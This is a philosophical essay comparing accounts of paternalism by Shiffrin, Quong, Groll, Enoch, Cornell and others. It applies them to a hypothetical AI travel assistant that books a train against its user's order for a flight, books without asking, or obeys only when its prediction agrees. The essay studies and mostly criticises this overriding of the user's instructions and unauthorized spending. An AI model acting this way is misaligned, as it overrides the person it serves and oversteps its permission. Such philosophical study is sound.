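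In version B, Dana has given no order, but Shiffrin does not require one. Begon explains that, on Shiffrin's account, acting before someone has considered a matter is paternalistic if the reason is distrust of her ability to choose well, even if she would have chosen the same thing. Whether the assistant acted paternalistically therefore depends on why it booked the train before Dana had considered the choice. If it expected her to pick the flight because she was tired, it acted paternalistically. If it expected her to pick the train whether or not she was tired, and booked early only because seats were running out, it showed no distrust of her judgment, though one might still object to the unauthorized spending.

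Shiffrin differs most sharply from the traditional view on version C, in which the assistant follows Dana's order only because its prediction agrees. Shiffrin's account suggests that this is paternalism, though less firmly than in version A. One could object that the assistant substitutes nothing when both judgments agree, and was only prepared to overrule Dana. But if agreement does not excuse an assistant that acts before Dana has decided, it is hard to see why it should excuse one that ignores her decision.

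In version D, Dana has decided that the assistant should act on its prediction, so the assistant carries out her judgment when it does. But if it still books the train after she orders the flight, it has to decide for itself which of her instructions counts. On Shiffrin's account, as in the case of the unwanted options, offering someone choices can also be paternalistic. If Dana has asked not to hear about routine bookings, and the assistant keeps presenting her with flights and trains because it thinks people ought to make their own choices, it overrides her decision about which decisions to make.

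## Quong: acting on a low opinion of someone's competence

Jonathan Quong's account of paternalism comes from an argument about what the state may subsidize. In *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), he argues against liberal perfectionists, who think the state should help people live worthwhile lives but should not force them to. A liberal perfectionist might, for instance, use taxes to make art gallery tickets cheaper. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, explains that Quong first asks why the state needs to do this at all. If people already have a fair share of rights and resources, those who value galleries can pay to visit them. Quong thinks perfectionists can rarely answer him without assuming that people would otherwise choose badly. He therefore regards most such policies as paternalistic, even though they force nobody.

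### The definition

On Quong's definition, which Begon quotes in full, A acts paternalistically towards B if two conditions hold:

- A tries to improve B's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values in a particular decision or situation that B faces.
- A does this because of a negative judgment about B: that even with the relevant information, B is not able to choose correctly or to handle the situation so that it serves those same ends.

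The condition about B's good excludes Shiffrin's cases of the park ranger and the interrupted question. Quong also defines paternalism without referring to a sphere of control, so he does not need the boundary that Shiffrin never draws. In his example, refusing to lend a friend £50 is paternalistic because the lender doubts that the friend will spend it well, and it doesn't matter whose money it is.

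The three abilities Quong has in mind are practical reasoning, willpower and the management of emotion. Someone might misjudge what a loan will cost her, know that she should save but spend the money anyway, or turn down a good job because she is angry with the interviewer. A person who steps in because he expects any of these failures is acting on a negative judgment of her abilities.

Ignorance is different because the definition concerns what A thinks B would do if B had the facts, and a person can reason well from incomplete facts. Someone can pull Mill's walker back from the unsafe bridge without thinking him foolish or weak-willed, believing only that he doesn't know it is unsafe. Quong says blameless ignorance of this kind does not involve a negative judgment. Begon infers that blameworthy ignorance might, as when someone never reads safety warnings, presumably because her ignorance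 reflects on how she makes decisions.

Paternalism in Quong's sense can give a person more options. Billingham adapts one of Quong's examples, in which his girlfriend offers to take him to his favourite restaurant if he finishes a conference paper that day. She makes the offer because she expects him to give in and watch football otherwise. He can still watch football or earn the dinner, but the offer is paternalistic because she acts on a low opinion of his willpower.

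### Why it might be wrong

In *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, Sládeček (2024) recounts why Quong rejects two common explanations of what is wrong with paternalism. The first is that each person is the best judge of her own good. Quong replies that other people sometimes know better, and not only about the means to her goals. The second is that autonomy matters more than welfare. Quong thinks this would allow too much paternalism, because the state could restrict any activity that threatens someone's capacity for autonomous choice. He also thinks it relies on an ideal that some reasonable people reject, such as those who prefer the obedience of a monastery. Sládeček defends a modest version of the best-judge argument. If someone spends fifteen minutes a day counting blades of grass because it calms her, nobody else is better placed to say whether the time is well spent.

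Quong's own explanation draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens have two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worth living. On this view, citizens should be treated as free and equal people who have both powers. Quong argues that a paternalist treats an adult as if she lacked the second power, at least temporarily, and that this is inconsistent with her moral status.

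Quong therefore considers paternalism presumptively wrong, meaning it always needs a special justification. In an interview with Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he says he is "not an absolutist about this", since sufficiently compelling reasons can defeat the presumption. He does not apply the presumption to young children or to people with very serious mental disabilities, who actually lack the ability to pursue a plan of life.

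The argument has a comparative and a non-comparative version. In the comparative version, the paternalist thinks someone lacks the judgment or willpower to choose well but does not think the same of himself, so he sets himself above her. In the non-comparative version, he treats her as lacking an ability that adults have, whatever he thinks of his own. Suppose a smoker who has failed to give up hides a friend's cigarettes. He can hardly claim to have more willpower than she does, but he still treats her as unable to carry out her own decision. Quong thinks most paternalistic acts are wrong in both ways.

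Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that the comparative version cannot apply to the state, at least if we think of the state as an abstract entity and not as the people who run it. He distinguishes "I can choose better for you than you can" from "I run my life better than you run yours." A state can act on the first thought, but it cannot sensibly think the second, because it has no life to run and no temptations to resist. "The state doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts," he writes. An assistant never has to get up for a dawn flight either, so if Turner is right, Dana can complain that her assistant treats her as unable to manage her mornings, but not that it thinks it manages its own better.

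### Cholbi's version

Cholbi groups Quong with Shiffrin and Groll as defenders of a "rational will" view, on which paternalism intrudes on a person's power to choose and act for reasons. Cholbi's own version requires more of the paternalist than Quong's does. Quong requires only a negative judgment, partly because someone can doubt another person's willpower without thinking his own is stronger. Cholbi thinks the paternalist always compares himself with the other person. A smoker who hides his friend's cigarettes may be as weak-willed as she is, but he believes he is better placed to enforce her decision. Cholbi also requires the paternalist to substitute his own judgment or agency for the other person's, so a low opinion and a wish to help are not enough.

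Cholbi also offers a way to rank paternalistic acts. He divides rational agency into three powers: recognizing that something is worth considering, deciding which of those things to pursue, and carrying out the decision. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink. She could try to keep him from ever learning that alcohol has any appeal, exaggerate its dangers so that he decides against it, or, if he has already decided not to drink, hide a friend's invitation to a bar. She deceives him in each case, but Cholbi thinks hiding the invitation is the least serious, because it leaves her son's goals as he set them, and keeping him ignorant is the most serious, because it determines which goals he can have.

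Other things being equal, this ranking implies that an assistant would treat Dana more paternalistically if it left dawn flights out of her search results, so that she never thought of taking one, than if it let her compare the options and then switched her booking. Yet the switch would probably annoy her more, because she would notice it.

### Whether a true belief can wrong anyone

David Enoch objects that a paternalist's low opinion of someone may be correct. As Begon reports his view, if the evidence shows that a person will decide badly or fail to follow through, we do not wrong her by believing "what the evidence sufficiently strongly indicates". The same holds for doubts about her abilities, since whether she has an ability is a question of fact. But if there is nothing wrong with the belief, it is hard to see how an act could be wrong merely because it rests on a low opinion of her.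 Turner adds that a bad motive may reflect poorly on someone's character, but we do not generally think it makes an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

Peter de Marneffe remarks that making a mistake does not make someone stupid. Turner also uses this remark against Quong's claim that a paternalist treats an adult as lacking an ability. A chess player who overlooks a threat has not lost the ability to play chess, and someone who warns him about it does not suggest that he has.

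A dispute about Quong's definition makes this problem worse. Matthew Kramer objects that subsidies rest on judgments about what people are disposed to do, not what they are able to do, and that a shopkeeper makes the same kind of judgment when she sets her prices. Billingham replies that Quong uses "capacity" to cover dispositions too, and that the shopkeeper differs because she acts for her own good and not her customers'. This defends the definition well, but if "she lacks the ability" can mean no more than "she will probably choose worse without help", saying it sounds much less like denying anyone's standing as an adult.

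Quong can answer that acting on a low opinion of someone's competence is wrong because it denies their equal moral status, not because of the belief itself. Turner accepts that denying someone's equal status would be wrong, but he does not think a negative judgment does so. Equal moral status cannot consist in equal abilities, because nobody thinks that people must be equally prudent to count equally. If it instead requires us to treat people as if they were equally able, then it requires us to pretend, and a defender of paternalism could reasonably reply "so much the worse for equal moral status".

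Turner suspects that Quong's real concern is social status, meaning how people regard one another and themselves. If the state singles out some people as needing help that others don't, their neighbours may start to look down on them. This harm is real, but it depends on people's attitudes and on who finds out. In Dana's case it would be small, since nobody else needs to know that her assistant changed the ticket, though she might come to think less of her own judgment.

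Cholbi defends the complaint about paternalism differently. He argues that any power of choice can go wrong, so people who respected it only when it worked perfectly would not be respecting it at all. He borrows Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect", that once someone has a minimum of competence, others should not let her strengths and weaknesses above that minimum determine how they treat her. Cholbi compares this to a judge who sets aside hearsay. The judge need not pretend that the hearsay is false, so the comparison helps to answer the charge that this kind of respect is make-believe.

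However, Cholbi's reply places the wrong in the paternalist's acting on the belief rather than in his holding it. Enoch holds a similar view, since he thinks a person's autonomy gives others a reason not to act on such beliefs. Quong could accept much of this, because his definition has always concerned acts and not private opinions. But he would then need to explain why this belief, unlike most true beliefs, should not guide action, and it is not enough to say that the belief is unflattering.

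### How much the account demands

Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that Quong's account places impossible demands on us if paternalism is prima facie wrong and we have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world. The demands could add up, since people constantly help their friends and relatives because they expect them to be tired, tempted or upset. If each of these acts is a wrong that needs justification, someone with a duty to reduce wrongs would have to examine her motives before every offer of help, and perhaps discourage other people's offers too.

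Quong could deny that we have such a duty. I can be obliged not to break my promises without being obliged to minimize broken promises in general. He could also say that in most everyday cases the benefits easily defeat the presumption. This second reply is weaker than it seems, because Quong writes of weighing the benefits of a paternalistic policy against a "substantial cost" to people's status. Turner takes this to mean that the wrong remains even when the benefits outweigh it. Billingham's girlfriend would then be doing something kind but slightly wrong. Anyone who finds that hard to believe should conclude either that Quong's definition is too broad or that some paternalism is not even presumptively wrong.

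Billingham, following Chris Mills, shows how someone could take the second option. Quong's argument relies on a Rawlsian view of what we must respect in one another. A liberal who cares more about autonomy could accept Quong's definition and still see nothing wrong with paternalism that protects or promotes autonomy. So the definition could be right even if the argument from moral status fails.

### Help from someone who knows her well

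Quong and Turner also disagree about whether paternalism is easier to justify when the paternalist knows the person well. Suppose a friend offers someone $50 to visit a nature park so that she will learn to appreciate it, and the state subsidizes tickets for the same reason. Quong thinks the friend is more likely to be justified, because the friend acts on detailed knowledge of one person, while the state treats everyone as needing an incentive.

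Turner thinks detailed knowledge can make matters worse. He imagines a stranger who posts free park tickets through letterboxes at random because she thinks people in general fail to appreciate nature. This is eccentric but fairly harmless. He then imagines that the tickets come from an acquaintance, who explains that she has noticed this failing in the recipient. Turner finds this much more objectionable, even though the sender is better informed, because it confronts the recipient with someone's opinion of her in particular.

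Dana's assistant is more like the acquaintance, since it bases its prediction on the information it has about her. By Quong's reasoning, this counts in the assistant's favour, but by Turner's it may count against it. However, the discomfort Turner describes comes from another person's scrutiny, and Dana might not mind a program's opinion in the same way.

### Why the assistant acted

In every version of Dana's case, the assistant acts for her good, so Quong's first condition holds. Whether it treats her paternalistically depends on the second, and we can't tell from the booking alone whether that condition holds. In version A, Dana orders the flight and the assistant books the train. If the airline has moved the departure an hour earlier without Dana hearing about it, and the assistant expects her to choose the train once she knows, it is judging her information, not her competence. But the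 assistant would be making a negative judgment in Quong's sense if it expected her to stick with the flight even if she knew everything relevant, because she always overestimates how well she copes without sleep.

Under either explanation, the assistant would book the same ticket and could send the same message. But if Dana was only missing a fact, the assistant could have told her about the new departure time and let her choose. Unless there was no time to ask, booking the train for her is some evidence that the assistant did not expect her to choose well even if she knew the new time.

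## Groll and Enoch: failing to treat a person's decision as final

For Quong, a paternalist acts on a low opinion of someone's competence. Daniel Groll thinks a doctor can do what her patient wants, because he wants it, and still treat him paternalistically. In Groll's view, once a competent patient has refused an operation, his doctor should stop treating what would be good for him as a question for her to settle.

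### Two patients who refuse the same operation

Groll compares two patients who need surgery to insert a feeding tube. Bob, the stroke patient, understands that the risks are small and the benefits large, but does not think the surgery is worth the risk and refuses it. Carl also refuses, but he is not competent to decide. He is somewhat confused about where he is and why, has a poor grasp of the risks and benefits, and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He has never been competent, so he left no earlier instructions, and a surrogate decides for him.

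Suppose the surrogate decides against surgery because Carl so clearly does not want it, and she gives his wish more weight than everything else combined. Bob's doctor doesn't operate either. Both women could give the same explanation, that he needs the tube but insists he does not want it.

Groll argues that the two refusals nevertheless work differently. Bob's refusal is an order that only Bob has the authority to give. His doctor may try to change his mind, but she cannot set the order aside by showing that it is bad for him. Groll calls a person's will structurally decisive when it settles what to do by excluding other considerations about that person's good.

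Carl's refusal matters only as a consideration about what is good for him. Forcing treatment on someone who resists can do more harm than good, especially if the treatment needs his continuing cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll adds, more controversially, that getting his way may be good for Carl in itself. Someone who lacks the competence to make a medical decision can still have enough of an idea of how his life should go to benefit from shaping it. The surrogate weighs all this against the medical benefits, and if Carl's wish outweighs them, his will is substantially decisive. A larger medical benefit might have justified treating Carl despite his refusal, but it would not justify operating on Bob despite his.

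The distinction helps with a disagreement Groll often heard at medical ethics conferences. Some clinicians thought an incompetent patient's current wishes counted for nothing, while others thought respecting his autonomy was still centrally important. Groll thinks each side was partly right. Carl cannot give his surrogate an order, but his wishes may still matter more than anything else.

### Reasons not to act on other reasons

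Groll's idea of structural decisiveness draws heavily on Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, retells two of Raz's examples. Ann, a banker, has to decide about an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is a good one, but it gives her a reason not to act on her assessment of it. Colin promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education only on the basis of the boy's interests. His promise excludes considerations such as his own convenience, but not justice to other people. Exclusionary reasons therefore differ in scope, meaning in which reasons they exclude.

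Groll explains the force of Bob's refusal by comparing orders with expert testimony. If I already know that a claim is false, an expert's word gives me no reason to believe it. But I can know that following an order will do no good and still have a reason to follow it, because it came from someone entitled to give it. Even if Bob's doctor is right that the tube would help him, his refusal still binds her.

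### The doctor who announces her decision

In the most important variation, Bob's doctor does what he wants because he wants it, but she treats his wish as one component of his good. She weighs it with everything else, as a good surrogate would for Carl, and concludes that Bob should not have the operation. She tells him, "I have decided that you should not have surgery," and gives his wish as her reason. Groll imagines Bob replying in surprise, "It was not your decision to make!"

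Bob cannot complain that the doctor acted against his will, or even that she ignored it. Groll therefore proposes the decisive reason criterion, on which A acts paternalistically towards B when A acts for B's good without treating B's will as structurally decisive in settling what A should do. He does not object if defenders of the traditional view prefer to say that the doctor disrespects Bob's will without being paternalistic, provided they recognize that she treats Bob differently from a doctor who simply accepts his refusal.

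The criterion also covers people who have not made up their minds and people who get what they want by luck, and both are problems for the traditional view. However, it makes paternalism very common. For example, Carl's surrogate acts paternalistically whatever she decides, because she can properly consider only his good. Groll accepts this because he thinks paternalism needs a justification and the surrogate plainly has one.

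Presents are a harder case for Groll, because the giver does not wait for her friend's decision. Groll's appeal to tacit permission works here only if the giver thinks that she needs the permission as well as that she has it. If she would stop once her friend withdrew it, she still treats her friend's will as structurally decisive.

### When this kind of paternalism is wrong

Groll considers two explanations of why the doctor wrongs Bob but the surrogate does not wrong Carl. One is the authority account, on which paternalism is unjustified when the other person's will has the authority to settle the matter. On this account, Bob's will has that authority and Carl's does not.

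Groll tests this account with the example of Eleanor, who owns a large company and wants to ban trans fats from its cafeteria purely for her employees' health. She surveys them, and they unanimously oppose the ban, though without particularly good reasons. She introduces it anyway. Groll expects many people to find this unjustified. Yet the employees have no obvious right to a particular menu, and Groll would not object if Eleanor had made the same change to cut the company's healthcare costs. To explain what Eleanor does wrong, a defender of the authority account has to claim that competent adults have a right that others not make decisions solely for their good. Groll thinks talk of rights seems out of place in a dispute about a cafeteria.

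Groll then imagines Zella, an employer whose employees petition her for the same ban. She is persuaded that it would be good for them and introduces it. She gives their wishes decisive weight in working out what is good for them, but does not think she needs their permission. She acts paternalistically under the decisive reason criterion, yet he sees nothing wrong with what she does. The authority account cannot distinguish between the two employers, because both groups of employees have the same authority over their own good.

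Groll prefers the sound judgment account. On this view, a paternalist acts wrongly if she fails to treat a competent person's will as structurally decisive partly because she believes the person will probably fail to exercise sound judgment. Eleanor believes this about her employees, but Zella does not. Carl's surrogate does nothing wrong, because Carl lacks the relevant capacity and so cannot fail to exercise it. Groll's view is close to Quong's, but Quong makes a low opinion of the person part of the definition of paternalism, while Groll uses it to explain which paternalistic acts are wrong.

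The sound judgment account fits Bob's case less well. Suppose his doctor thinks his refusal is sensible, but still weighs it up and announces that she has decided. She doesn't doubt his judgment, yet his protest seems just as reasonable. Groll concedes that the account is less intuitive when someone clearly has a right to make the choice. He also leaves open the "hard question" of why it should be wrong to act on a low estimate of someone's judgment when the estimate is correct.

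By 2018, Groll had more or less accepted de Marneffe's and Enoch's criticisms of the idea that an insulting motive explains the wrong. He now defended the general right that had seemed out of place in the cafeteria case, the same right he thinks Rob violates by hiding his car keys from Fatima. This version of his view easily accounts for Eleanor's case and can also account for Zella's. Zella's employees authorized the ban by asking for it, so any remaining fault lies in her belief that she did not need their authorization.

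### Enoch on true beliefs that should not guide action

David Enoch's 2016 proposal addresses Groll's hard question. Enoch had argued against Quong that believing what the evidence shows about someone does not wrong her. Begon explains that Enoch thinks the wrong lies in acting on the belief. A person's autonomy gives others an exclusionary reason not to act on their judgment that she will choose badly, however well founded it is. The paternalist's mistake is to give that judgment weight when deciding what to do.

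Enoch applies this to Quong's example of a friend who asks for a loan and will probably spend it on drugs. The friend can ask why his spending is the lender's business, and in Enoch's view a lender who refuses because he believes the money will probably go on drugs denies the value of the friend's autonomy over his own life.

Enoch's account differs from Groll's in two ways that matter for Dana. First, Groll thinks Bob's refusal binds his doctor because Bob has made a decision, whereas on Enoch's account autonomy could give a reason to disregard doubts about someone's judgment even before she has decided anything. Second, if autonomy excludes only the belief that someone will choose badly, it excludes nothing when the paternalist thinks she has chosen well. Van Oosterum reads Enoch more broadly, as saying that autonomy excludes acting for a person's well-being in general. On that reading,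 the doctor who announces her decision also acts wrongly.

### Whether exclusion rules out too much

Van Oosterum argues that exclusionary reasons cannot explain why paternalism is usually, but not always, wrong. In a case he adapts from Richard Arneson, Tom is so upset by a disappointment, such as losing a job he wanted, that he intends to kill himself. Tom is neither mentally ill nor incompetent, he knows he will probably change his mind, and he has refused his friends' appeals to think again. Van Oosterum thinks that stopping Tom is justified, and that only a very staunch opponent of paternalism would disagree.

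If Tom's autonomy excludes acting for his good, nobody may stop him for his own sake, however much good is at stake. Groll and Enoch do not want to accept this conclusion. But if his autonomy gives way once enough is at stake, it seems to be an ordinary reason that other reasons can outweigh. Raz warned that exclusionary reasons would lose what makes them distinctive if they had to be weighed against the reasons they exclude.

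One possible solution is to limit the exclusion, as Colin's promise is limited, so that autonomy excludes ordinary benefits but not the most serious ones. Van Oosterum considers several ways to draw this line and finds them all arbitrary or unconvincing. An exception only for suicide is ad hoc. A threshold of suffering is hard to set, and it imposes an outside standard on people who are supposed to decide for themselves how much pain to accept. An exception for uninformed desires does not help, because Tom is not missing any information.

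Van Oosterum prefers to weigh the reasons for and against interfering. The strength of these reasons depends on facts such as how much good is at stake, how significant the choice is to the person and perhaps how close the two people are. The reason to stop Tom is stronger because he stands to lose the rest of a possibly good life over a choice that does not seem very significant by his own standards. On this view, paternalism is wrong when someone acts for another person's good even though the reasons to leave her alone are stronger.

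Groll and Enoch could reply with a distinction that van Oosterum himself discusses, between wronging someone and acting wrongly. If I break a promise to meet a friend to help an injured stranger, I wrong my friend but do the right thing. Perhaps whoever stops Tom also wrongs him but does the right thing.

Van Oosterum argues that Jonathan Parry, a philosopher who defends a stricter version of exclusion, cannot give this reply. Parry (2024), in *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, holds that people have a right to control whether others use their good, just as they control the use of their bodies and property. If someone rejects a benefit, others may not justify their actions by appealing to it. On this view, Tom's good cannot justify stopping him. Groll and Enoch make a weaker claim. By van Oosterum's own description, they accept that a person's good is a real reason and hold only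 that others should not be moved by it. They can therefore say that Tom's good is great enough to justify wronging him. Groll's later paper supports this, since he does not treat the right over one's own good as absolute.

This reply still requires some threshold, but the threshold can be imprecise without turning exclusion into weighing. A promise to meet a friend for lunch rules out staying at home for the sake of a comfortable sofa, however comfortable the sofa is. A serious enough emergency justifies breaking the promise, even though nobody can say exactly how serious it has to be.

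A better reason to keep exclusion is that weighing reasons cannot explain Bob's protest. His doctor does not operate, and the reasons she acts on are stronger than the reasons against them, so by van Oosterum's test she has done nothing wrong. Enoch made the related point to van Oosterum that a paternalist who weighs up whether to interfere may already be getting involved in something that is not his business. Van Oosterum answers that this point is not always strong, because some uses of autonomy are more valuable than others, and that it would be callous to leave Tom alone. That is convincing about Tom, but it does not give Bob's doctor the authority to decide whether Bob's refusal should stand.

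### An assistant that obeys for the wrong reason

Version A, in which Dana orders the flight and the assistant books the train, is paternalistic under the decisive reason criterion. Her order should have settled which journey to book, even if the train would have been better for her.

In version C, Dana orders the train and gets it, but only because the assistant's prediction matches her order. Bob's doctor decided against surgery because Bob did not want it, whereas this assistant would have booked the train even if Dana had ordered the flight. Her order is therefore not even substantially decisive, which makes her position worse than Bob's in that respect. A different assistant might give her order great weight when working out what would be good for her, and follow it for that reason. That assistant would treat her as the doctor treats Bob, and would still be paternalistic under Groll's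 criterion.

It is less clear whether the assistant wrongs Dana in version C. If van Oosterum is right, it does not, because there was no stronger reason to book anything else. On the narrower reading of Enoch, it may not either, since the assistant thinks she has chosen well. On the sound judgment account, it may still wrong her, depending on why it compares her orders with its predictions. Groll says a paternalist need only be partly motivated by the belief that their own judgment is needed as a check on the other person's. If the developer added the comparison because users often choose badly, the assistant treats Dana's judgment as needing a check even on days when it finds nothing to correct.

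A train ticket matters far less than an operation, but Dana's complaint is better understood as an objection to the assistant's general policy than to this booking. She thought she was giving orders, but the assistant was treating them as proposals for it to approve.

### Whether version B is like a present

In version B, Dana has not made a decision that the assistant could treat as final. Booking the train for her good therefore looks paternalistic, unless she has tacitly permitted it, as friends tacitly permit each other to give presents.

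Groll's later paper could help defend the assistant. Groll suggests that romantic partners give each other broad, loosely defined permission to look after each other, so they don't need approval for every kindness. Students give a professor more limited permission, which allows her to demand drafts they would rather not write. Dana might have given a similar permission when she connected her bank account to an assistant that can book travel without asking.

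But giving someone access does not give them permission for every use of it. Someone who gives a neighbour a key to water the plants has not agreed to let him choose new curtains. Groll recognizes the danger of inventing a tacit permission whenever help seems harmless. He says we have to consider details such as the relationship between the two people and what one has authorized the other to do in the past. Long-established customs make this fairly easy with presents. There are few such customs for software that spends its user's money, so the evidence has to come mainly from Dana. Tacit permission is plausible if she has welcomed similar bookings before, but doubtful if this is the first one.

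The assistant must also treat Dana's permission as necessary. If she says she would rather choose her own trains and it keeps booking them because they are good for her, it is no longer like a friend giving presents. If it stopped at once, it would have a better claim to be acting with permission, though stopping would not prove that it had permission for the first booking.

The newer version of Parry's theory makes version B harder to defend. His 2024 talk focused on benefits that people reject, and Dana has not rejected the train. But according to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), his published paper holds that others wrong us when they try to benefit us "without adequately consulting our will". The assistant could have consulted Dana with a short message. Unless she has indicated that she doesn't want such questions, or the ticket was about to sell out, guessing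 that she would give permission seems inadequate.

In version D, Dana has explicitly told the assistant to do what she would want on reflection, so it treats her decision as final when it acts on its prediction. Bob could likewise tell his doctor to do whatever she thinks best. If Dana then orders the flight, the decisive reason criterion does not determine which of her two instructions the assistant should treat as final. Groll discusses but sets aside a related problem, in which a patient's earlier and current wishes conflict and his mental abilities have declined in between. Dana is competent when she gives each instruction, so the assistant cannot dismiss her later order as a surrogate might dismiss a confused patient's.

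## Cornell: what the act says about the person, and whether a machine needs a motive

Shiffrin, Quong and Groll all identify paternalism by how the paternalist thinks, so their accounts are awkward to apply to an assistant that may not think at all. The legal scholar Nicolas Cornell looks instead at what an act implies. On his definition, A's act is paternalistic towards B if it gives B some benefit and implies that A knows better than B what will benefit B.

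An act is paternalistic only if a reasonable person could see it as help, even if it does more harm than good. Shouting "I know better than you" at someone is rude but not paternalistic, and killing a man in the sincere hope of sending him to heaven isn't paternalistic either. "Knowing better" also covers being better at carrying out a decision, as in Shiffrin's case of the hidden cigarettes.

Cornell thinks paternalism is wrong when, and because, its message is insulting. This gives him a reply to Enoch's point that a low opinion of someone may be correct. A stranger who tells a man in the street that he is overweight insults him even if it is true.

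### Why not coercion?

Cornell compares two husbands whose wives work too much. One rearranges his wife's meetings, rents a sailing boat, and turns up at her office on a Friday. He takes her briefcase and pulls her to the door over her meek protests. The other never forces his wife to do anything. He hides her BlackBerry where she will forget it, urges their daughter to ring and say she misses her, makes the home office harder to work in, and sometimes fails to pass on phone messages.

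Cornell finds the second husband's behaviour worse, although his wife can resist each measure more easily. One forceful act in an otherwise respectful marriage implies only that the husband knows better on this occasion, while a steady pattern of mild ones implies that his wife cannot run her own life. If Cornell is right, the amount of force cannot be what makes paternalism objectionable.

Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, explains the contrast without mentioning insult. How much an intervention reduces someone's autonomy depends not only on force but also on how many of her choices it affects and how valuable the lost options are. The first wife loses a weekend, while the second loses control over the structure of her working life. This explanation is at least as good as Cornell's, so the two marriages count against a narrow focus on force but not against the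 broader view that paternalism is wrong because it reduces autonomy.

The example also assumes that a loving relationship softens the act's message. Bengtson and Midtgaard doubt this in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*. They imagine a woman who intercepts a message to her friend from a man she thinks will break her friend's heart. The two often discuss the friend's bad taste in men, yet the friend could still reasonably ask how she dared to meddle. Cornell can answer that choosing a partner matters far more than attending a Friday meeting, and that even isolated paternalism can be insulting when it concerns something so important.

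### Why not intention?

Cornell's most general argument uses a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Alfred wants to kill his sick wife and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. He is still permitted to give it to her, because she needs it to live. His intention reflects badly on him but doesn't make the act impermissible. Cornell concludes that if paternalism can make an act impermissible, paternalism cannot depend on intention.

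Someone could reply that paternalism is like malice, a fault in a person's attitude rather than in what she does. Cornell finds this plausible, but points out that people cite paternalism as a reason not to pass a law, before anyone has acted on any motive.

Cornell also thinks people can be paternalistic by accident. A park ranger puts up a sign forbidding climbing to protect delicate lichens. There have been accidents nearby, and climbers take the sign as a judgment on their ability to look after themselves. Cornell says the ranger has been paternalistic, even though she never thought about the climbers. Turner replies that the climbers have made a reasonable mistake about her motive. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, also thinks that calling the sign paternalistic stretches the concept needlessly. Turner and Fox's reading is simpler, since the climbers would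 presumably withdraw their complaint once they heard about the lichens.

The argument from group decisions is stronger. Suppose a legislature makes motorcyclists wear helmets. Some members want to protect riders, some want to save on healthcare, some have taken donations from a helmet manufacturer, and others are following their constituents. The law has no single motive. Asking whether it would have passed if no member had wanted to protect riders doesn't settle whether it is paternalistic. If every member voted to protect riders but would otherwise have voted for it to save money, the law would not count as paternalistic by this test, even though everyone supported it for paternalistic reasons. The test also doesn't help an undecided member, who would have to guess her colleagues' motives while they were guessing hers.

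### Who reads the message, and how much it matters

Cornell argues that what an act implies depends on which justifications are available for it, whatever the real motive was. Daylight saving time gets people up earlier for their own good, but it doesn't imply that they are bad at deciding when to get up, because most people cannot change their working hours alone and the government can say that it is solving a coordination problem. The helmet law has no such defence. Telling riders that their injuries cost the public money still implies that they choose badly, and it also implies that others care only about the expense.

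Turner objects that this makes paternalism depend too much on reputation. Suppose two governments ban smoking in public places to protect non-smokers, and only one of them has a record of meddling in people's lives for their own good. On Cornell's account, only that government's ban is paternalistic. Now suppose the other government secretly wants to protect smokers from themselves. Because nobody suspects this, its ban still does not count as paternalistic. Turner thinks this is absurd, because it makes secret paternalism impossible. He adds that, on this account, a government could remove the wrong through decades of successful public relations, if citizens came to see such policies as signs of respect.

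Cornell can accept part of this. He says that mild nudges in Stalinist Russia might be more objectionable than a rare strong push in libertarian Montana. He can also say that a government that hides its aims commits a separate wrong, deception. The helmet case suggests that an official explanation does not always change what a policy implies.

But secret paternalism remains a serious problem. Cornell might say that an act means what a fully informed observer would take it to mean. The secretly protective ban would then be paternalistic, but the ranger's sign would not be, because the observer would know about the lichens, so Cornell cannot easily count both as paternalistic.

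Insult may also be too minor a wrong to explain what is wrong with the most serious cases of paternalism. Turner thinks that if a seat-belt law insults adults at all, the insult is trivial. Cornell would partly agree, since he thinks that people should be humble enough to accept some criticism of their judgment and that objecting to every case of paternalism is arrogant. But a doctor who operates on a patient despite the patient's refusal does something much worse than insult him. Cornell could reply that the operation is also an assault, and that his theory explains only what the paternalism adds. That reply is consistent, but it means that paternalism explains rather little of what is wrong in the cases people care about most.

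### Whether software can be the paternalist

If paternalism requires a motive and software has none, Dana's assistant cannot be paternalistic, whatever it books. There are three ways to avoid this conclusion: find something in the software that functions as a motive, look for the motive in the company that made it, or follow Cornell and drop the requirement.

Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, takes the first approach. He considers apps that analyse a user's data, work out which behaviour would improve her health and steer her towards it. He accepts that apps have no intentions and no concept of the good, so he revises Dworkin's definition to fit them. His version requires only that the app's behaviour is directed at a goal and that the app acts as if it had a notion of what is good for her. In practice, the app compares her data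 with a target that programmers have set.

He also denies that installing an app means consenting to everything it does. Suppose an app detects that a user likely has a food intolerance and silently drops some foods from its suggestions. The user can object to this just as she could object to a friend who has general permission to advise her but hides options he thinks are bad for her.

Goal-directed behaviour alone is too broad a test for paternalism. A phone's autocorrect has the goal of replacing what someone typed with what she probably meant, but few people would call it paternalistic. Applying the earlier accounts to software requires a closer match for the attitude each describes. For Shiffrin, this could be a rule that ranks the assistant's prediction above Dana's order. For Quong, it could be a forecast that she would choose badly even with all the facts, and for Groll, a design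 that treats her order as one input among many. Engineers could test for some of these features by changing Dana's order and observing what the assistant does.

Fox argues that a paternalist must act out of care for the particular person, a requirement that is harder for software to meet. He thinks this care tempers the insult because it acknowledges that she matters. He contrasts the paternalist with an impartial utilitarian, who interferes with people to maximize total happiness and might make someone happier without caring about him. Dana's assistant serves her rather than total happiness, but if it cares about nobody, it lacks the motive Fox requires, as the utilitarian does, and on his view its switch would not be paternalism. Dana would gain little from this, since the assistant would still have intruded on her decision and would lack the partial excuse that care gives a paternalist.

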